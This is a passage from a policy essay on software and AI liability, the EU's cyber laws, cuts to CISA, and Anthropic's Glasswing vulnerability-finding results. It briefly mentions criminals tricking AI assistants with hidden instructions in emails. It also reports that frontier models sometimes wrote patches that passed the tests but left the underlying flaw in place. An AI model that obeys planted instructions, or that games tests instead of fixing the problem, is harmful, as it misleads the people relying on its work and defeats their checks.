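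The payroll company may also have bought its model from someone else. In 1916 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo held Buick responsible for a car's faulty wheel, even though another firm had made the wheel, because Buick should have inspected the parts it used. By that reasoning the payroll company would be liable for the whole assistant. But Cardozo expected only "ordinary and simple tests", and no simple test can show how a model will respond to every email a criminal might write. There is a good case for making the model's developer share the liability, at least for weaknesses it knew about and did not disclose.

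### The industry's objections

The software industry objects mainly to the cost. Henry Young of the trade group BSA told The Record that the more time companies spend thinking about liability, the less they may spend on "higher-value activities". The industry also warns that liability would wreck innovation. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, dismissed that warning, noting that cars had not been "litigated out of existence".

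She is right that an industry can survive liability, but a law could still favour large vendors, which can more easily afford lawyers and compliance staff. Dempsey answers that clear rules help innovation because developers know what the law expects of them. This is a good argument for his floor, but a weaker one for the test above it, because companies would still end up in court over what was reasonable.

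Opponents also say that it is unfair to punish a vendor for someone else's crime, and that insecure software is not the biggest problem because phishing does so much damage. But the law already holds some businesses responsible for crimes they could have foreseen. A hotel that leaves a broken lock on a guest's door may have to pay after a burglary, even though the burglar is the main culprit. Phishing also depends partly on product design, since a stolen password is much less useful if the product requires multi-factor authentication. The objection is still a good reason to require customers to prove that a particular flaw caused their loss.

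Open-source software raises a different problem, because its developers are often volunteers who earn nothing from the companies that use their code. The 2023 strategy said that responsibility should not fall on the open-source developer of a component used in a company's commercial product. This protects volunteers and gives companies a reason to check the code they use. On another Lawfare podcast, John Speed Meyers and Paul Gibert of Chainguard questioned the conventional wisdom on how liability should deal with open-source software. But the volunteers' position is mainly a reason to choose the defendant carefully, and it does little to excuse companies that sell finished products.

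### Why the proposal stalled

Legal scholars have discussed software liability since the 1980s, and the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, a bipartisan group that Congress set up, recommended it before 2023. The government adopted roughly 80% of the commission's 82 recommendations, but not this one.

The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director took charge of the proposal. It gathered legal scholars for a symposium in spring 2024, and a few weeks later BSA hosted a meeting between the office and software companies. Sharma, who attended the symposium, called it a good first step but said it left many very important matters largely untouched. She worried that so much consultation with vendors would lead to "regulatory capture", in which an industry comes to control the policy meant to restrain it.

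Officials had not settled even the basic form of the law. The Atlantic Council explained that a liability regime can work through the courts, where injured customers sue, or through a regulator that sets requirements and often enforces them itself. Legal experts urged the White House to rely on lawsuits, but its officials were considering a more regulatory approach, at least for setting the standard of care. Dempsey preferred lawsuits between businesses because he doubted that any agency had the expertise and resources to enforce the rules.

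In autumn 2024 the White House expected to finish its consultations by the end of March 2025, two months after the presidential term ended. The administration left office that January without sending Congress a draft law, and its successor inherited a set of options. Trey Herr of the Atlantic Council had blamed a willingness to defer to industry. "Liability is hard," he said, but he thought it was much harder to push an industry to act without political will. Legal difficulty and deference to industry are both plausible explanations. The legal problems were real, but two years is a long time to work on them without publishing a draft for criticism.

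Congress still has not enacted a general software liability law. An article in Lawfare supported such a law but also argued that the Trump administration could take useful steps without waiting for one. The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional suggested that an explicit law may be unnecessary because ordinary tort law, under which people sue over wrongful harm, always applies. Tort law offers some protection to people who are injured by an AI system and never signed a contract with its maker, but less to business customers such as Delta, whose contracts limit what they can recover.

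Senators have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers over defective designs. Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced that June, would protect developers from some lawsuits over professionals' use of their systems if they published certain information about their models. This protection resembles the safe harbor in the 2023 strategy, but without the new liability that the strategy paired with it.

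Two other senators, Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds, urged the administration in October 2026 to mandate federal AI safety standards and independent testing, according to Johnson (2026) in *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*. Such standards would not compensate anyone, but they could give courts a way to measure reasonable care. Meanwhile, the industry continues to make voluntary promises, including an August 2026 letter on improving cyber defences in the age of AI, signed by more than 200 companies. *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire*, a commentary in CyberScoop, noted that the letter set no binding targets and left customers to enforce it.

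### What Europe has done

The European Union has gone further, with one law that regulates products and another that lets people claim compensation. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. It requires vendors to ship products with secure default settings and without known exploitable flaws, and to fix new flaws during a set support period. Regulators can fine a company up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Under the timetable adopted in 2024, vendors had to report actively exploited flaws from September 2026, but the main requirements apply only from December 2027. The Act also covers AI software, but it largely excludes stand-alone cloud services, so it may not cover some AI products that customers use only through a website.

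The EU's new Product Liability Directive lets people claim compensation for harm from a defective product without proving that the maker was careless. In *Dancing on the Third Rail*, a briefing for NIST, Teplinsky (2025) highlighted this strict liability and the directive's broad definition of a product, which includes software and AI systems. Hyperdimensional wrote that the EU's liability rules do not apply to AI, apparently confusing the directive with a separate AI liability proposal that the European Commission withdrew. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and it covers only products that go on sale after that date.

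The directive is tougher than Dempsey's proposal in some ways. Vendors cannot disclaim this liability by contract, and they get no general safe harbor for following good practice. They can argue that nobody could have discovered the defect with the knowledge of the time, but that would be a weak defense in a case about prompt injection, which is already well known.

It is also much narrower, compensating individuals for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of personal data files, but not businesses for lost revenue. Delta could not have used it to recover its $500 million, nor could the clinics in the payroll example have used it to recover their losses. Most of the losses that Dempsey wanted to shift back to vendors would stay where they are.

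Nobody can yet say whether either law makes software safer, because the Act's main requirements do not apply for another year and the directive does not cover products already on sale. The evidence so far consists of impressions, such as Shane Fry's that manufacturers assigned engineers to security once the Act was in force. If products improve after 2027, researchers will find it hard to separate the effect of the fines from that of the lawsuits, because both laws will apply at the same time.

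## Whether CISA could carry the programme

Easterly's programme depended on CISA, which had no power over the companies she wanted to change. It also depended on CISA's staff, and the agency lost about a third of them in the year after she left.

### What CISA could require

CISA can give binding orders to civilian federal agencies, for instance to patch a flaw by a set date because attackers are already exploiting it, but it cannot order vendors to sell better products. In January 2026, Utility Dive reported that CISA was still working on a rule requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyberattacks. The government would learn of more break-ins under that rule, but the rule would not require vendors to prevent them.

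Easterly saw advantages in this lack of power. "We weren't law enforcement, we weren't a regulator," she told the Just Security podcast in mid-2025. She argued that companies will not share information if they suspect the government is there to regulate them or slow them down. One of her examples was Log4j, widely used software in which a severe flaw became public in December 2021. Researchers worked out how attackers might exploit the flaw, CISA and its partners shared the researchers' findings, and companies built defences against those attacks. CISA had feared devastating attacks on businesses around the world, and she thought this cooperation was one reason they did not happen.

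The Log4j response is a good argument for relying on trust in an emergency, when CISA and the companies want the same thing. Secure by design is a harder request, because the vendor pays for the work and its customers get most of the benefit. Easterly's argument also leaves room for another body to regulate. In the same interview, she complained that duplicated rules in banking had become box-ticking, but she praised the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as close to CISA's principles. A government could keep CISA as the trusted partner and leave enforcement to the courts or another agency.

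The Biden administration tried to put some pressure on vendors through federal purchasing. Agencies had to obtain a statement from the producer of certain software before using it, on a common form that CISA had developed (Inside Government Contracts, *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement*, 2026). Vendors vouched for their own development practices, so the form was much weaker than an inspection. But it had more force than the pledge, because knowingly lying to the federal government is a crime.

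The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew the requirement on 23 January 2026. OMB's director, Russell Vought, called the process "unproven and burdensome" in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026) and said it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware and write their own policies for checking it. They may use the old form or write contracts that let them demand a software bill of materials, but neither is required.

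Vought had a point that the old rule neglected hardware, and a form that vendors fill in about themselves can easily become a formality. But the new policy relies on each agency knowing what to ask for, and a small agency may not. SC Media's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure by design concepts* recommended CISA's software buying guide, but following that guide is also voluntary.

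The attestation rule was mandatory, but it lasted little longer than the voluntary programme's leadership. OMB had created it by memo and could end it the same way. Because a binding executive policy can end as quickly as a pledge, critics who want something firmer need an act of Congress.

### Staff and money

CISA shrank from roughly 3,300 employees to about 2,200, according to Nextgov/FCW's *House Democrats ask GAO to review CISA workforce cuts* (2026). An internal agency report, which Bennie Thompson entered into the record of a House hearing in January 2026, counted at least 998 people who had quit, lost their jobs or transferred since President Trump returned to office.

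Budget documents give higher numbers because they count all funded positions, including empty ones. CISA had about 3,732 positions in May 2025, when the administration proposed cutting them to 2,649, as Federal News Network reported in *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). The following year's request started from the same 3,732 because the positions remained after staff left. The administration asked to eliminate 867 of them and cut the budget by about $385 million, to $2.49 billion, according to AFCEA, an association for defence and security professionals. That would leave 2,865 positions, still several hundred more than the number of staff CISA had.

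Madhu Gottumukkala, then CISA's acting head, told the January hearing that "we have the staff that we need" and that capability "is measured by outcomes, not head count". The principle is reasonable, but he repeatedly declined to say how the cuts had affected the agency's work. By March his successor, Nick Andersen, was planning to hire more than 300 people, and the homeland security secretary later said CISA might need roughly 600. In September 2026 about 250 prospective hires were waiting for clearance (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*).

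Nobody outside CISA seems to know exactly which abilities it lost. In August 2026 five House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, to find out. They wrote that "little is known" about the effect on CISA's programmes (Office of Rep. James Walkinshaw, 2026). GAO confirmed receiving the request but had not yet decided whether to accept it. None of their four questions mentions AI, so even a full audit might not show whether CISA has the people to judge an AI system's security.

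The cuts fell heavily on the staff a voluntary programme needs most. Security Management's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes* cited a report that CISA had laid off almost everyone in its Stakeholder Engagement Division. Easterly said on the podcast that people "don't trust institutions. They trust people." If she is right, a new official cannot simply take over relationships a departing one spent years building, so layoffs would damage her programme more than they would damage a set of written rules.

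Trump's quarrel with CISA was mostly about its work on the 2020 election and misinformation, and had little to do with software. A regulator in the same quarrel could also have lost its inspectors. A liability law that injured customers could enforce in court would have depended much less on who ran CISA.

### The programme after Easterly

Jack Cable left CISA in January 2025, and Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, who had led the programme with him, announced their departures on 21 April, according to MeriTalk. Neither Lord nor Zabierek gave a reason. Bridget Bean, the acting director, said CISA's commitment to the principles was "steadfast" while its approaches "evolve", CyberScoop reported in *Multiple top CISA officials behind 'Secure by Design' resign*.

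Guidance is the most visible remnant of the programme. Jamison (2026) reports in *CISA, International Partners Issue Guidance on Vulnerability Disclosure Programs* that CISA, the National Security Agency and partners from Japan, the UK and the Netherlands published advice in July 2026 on setting up programmes through which outsiders can report flaws. This continues work on one of the pledge's seven goals. In 2025 Easterly was encouraged that CISA was still publishing documents with its allies, including one on secure AI.

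CISA also still supports the CVE catalogue, which gave outsiders their best means of checking vendors' promises. The catalogue almost shut down in April 2025. In September 2026, CISA published a plan to improve it, but Starks (2026) reported in *CISA outlines improvement plan for CVE program* that experts were sceptical because the plan did not address problems with software identifiers and CISA had not released baseline figures. A month later, Lindsey Cerkovnik, who helped oversee CISA's tracking of software flaws, was reported to be leaving after nearly six years.

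CISA has had no Senate-confirmed director since Easterly. The latest nominee, Mike LoSapio of the software company Palantir, promised senators in November 2026 a "gap analysis" of the effects of the cuts, according to Matishak (2026), in *CISA nominee LoSapio vows to bolster cyber defenses while denying Jan. 6*. LoSapio compared CISA to the 911 emergency line. The comparison may not represent his whole policy, but an emergency line helps people after something has gone wrong, while Easterly wanted to prevent more incidents from happening.

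Lord and Zabierek have continued the work outside government. They joined the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, in 2025 and launched a nonprofit, the Software Safety Institute, on 9 November 2026. Zabierek and Lord (2026) said in *Introducing the Software Safety Institute* that they would measure the state of software security, try to change the market forces and policies that shape it, and raise the public's expectations of vendors. They had already helped write a response to a government consultation on the National Vulnerability Database, which adds detail to CVE records. The response argued that software makers should be responsible for the quality of these records from the start.

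The institute could do some things better than CISA, which would not verify the pledge or endorse products. As a private body, it could compare vendors by name, campaign for a liability law and keep its staff when the presidency changes hands. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, offers a precedent by publishing crash-test ratings that car buyers can use.

The Software Safety Institute cannot order a federal agency to patch anything or make a vendor answer its questions. It also has to raise its own money, and its founders invited organisations that "buy, build, or study software" to become partners. Some could be companies whose products it ought to judge. It may well become the independent reviewer that Cable wanted for the pledge, though it had not announced any vendor ratings at its launch.

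### Easterly's hope that AI will repair software

Easterly has also come to hope that AI will make secure software much cheaper. In *The End of Cybersecurity*, she wrote that much of the code behind critical infrastructure is decades old and that rewriting it securely had cost too much to make business sense, but that AI could now help fix such problems "across entire digital ecosystems". In a 2025 talk to users of the software company AuditBoard, she predicted that this would lead to "the end of cybersecurity". Enterprise Security Tech's *The end of cybersecurity as we know it* explained that she meant a world in which attackers still exist but breaches are rare.

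She made this prediction conditional on people building and governing the AI securely, and on the government, large companies and investors changing the economic incentives. Cheaper repairs would make it easier for vendors to do what she had been asking, but vendors would still need a reason to do it.

Mick Leach of the security company Abnormal AI replied that better code does not stop attackers from tricking people. He was right, and it would not stop them from tricking language models with hidden instructions either. His other objection, that AI struggles to detect flaws nobody has exploited before, has become much less convincing since he made it.

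In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to its Mythos model to search important software for flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source projects itself. By 2 November its models had found 37,966 possible flaws, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026). Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and judged 94% to be real. Anthropic had reported 5,087 to the maintainers of 680 projects.

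Maintainers have fixed only a small share of the flaws found by Anthropic's Glasswing. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found 217 marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that another 4,866 had gone to maintainers but were not marked as fixed. VulnCheck also found that the number marked as fixed had risen by only 15 in two months, while Anthropic had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws.

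VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, chose the less favourable of two counts. Cornelißen (2026) pointed out in *Glasswing* that Anthropic's dashboard also lists 629 flaws for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not the ledger marks them as fixed. That count is a better measure of repair. It rose by about 200 over roughly the same two months, from the 421 that Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*.

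The dashboard still shows flaws being found faster than maintainers patch them. In May, maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, according to figures that Openwall (2026) reproduced. By November they had patched 12%, but the number without a patch had tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Many of those reports were recent, so some patches are probably on the way.

Checking the findings is a bottleneck too. Anthropic acknowledged in *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) that it did not have enough people to validate its models' findings. It has sent maintainers 3,225 findings without an outside check, some at the maintainers' request. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 that VulnCheck could follow, he had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low severity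 and had nine left to assess. Garrity also found that Claude had rated 91.5% of a set of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3% of them.

AI could help write the patches, but it does not yet do so reliably. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet's *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* tested two 2026 models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, on six serious and complex flaws. The tests varied the instructions and the way the models worked, such as writing one patch outright or improving it after feedback. Few patches closed every known route for an attack without wrongly changing how the program behaved, which was the standard for success. The models often closed only some routes, or added code that passed the tests but left the underlying cause in place. Six difficult flaws are too few to show how AI would do on ordinary ones, and later models may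 do better, but the results are a good reason to keep skilled engineers involved.

Commercial vendors may be repairing their products faster than open-source maintainers can. Anthropic's ledger leaves out flaws that companies such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own software. Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* said one Palo Alto Networks release contained over five times as many patches as usual, and Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic has an interest in reporting this, and it did not say how many flaws remained.

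More patches also mean more work for the customers who have to install them, which was Easterly's original complaint about the industry. AI would serve secure by design better if vendors used it to remove flaws before release, a possibility that Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2025) described. A vendor racing a competitor to market would still be tempted to skip that step.

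Liability could add pressure on vendors, but it would not apply to every maintainer with a backlog. All 5,087 flaws that Anthropic reported are in open-source projects, and Anthropic does not publish how many of those projects depend on volunteers. Companies clearly back some of them. The published entries include ClamAV, which Cisco owns, and more than a dozen flaws in wolfSSL, which a company of the same name develops and sells. The 2023 strategy would have spared volunteers from liability, so the threat of a lawsuit would not make them work faster, but it could push the companies that sell products containing their code to write the patches themselves.
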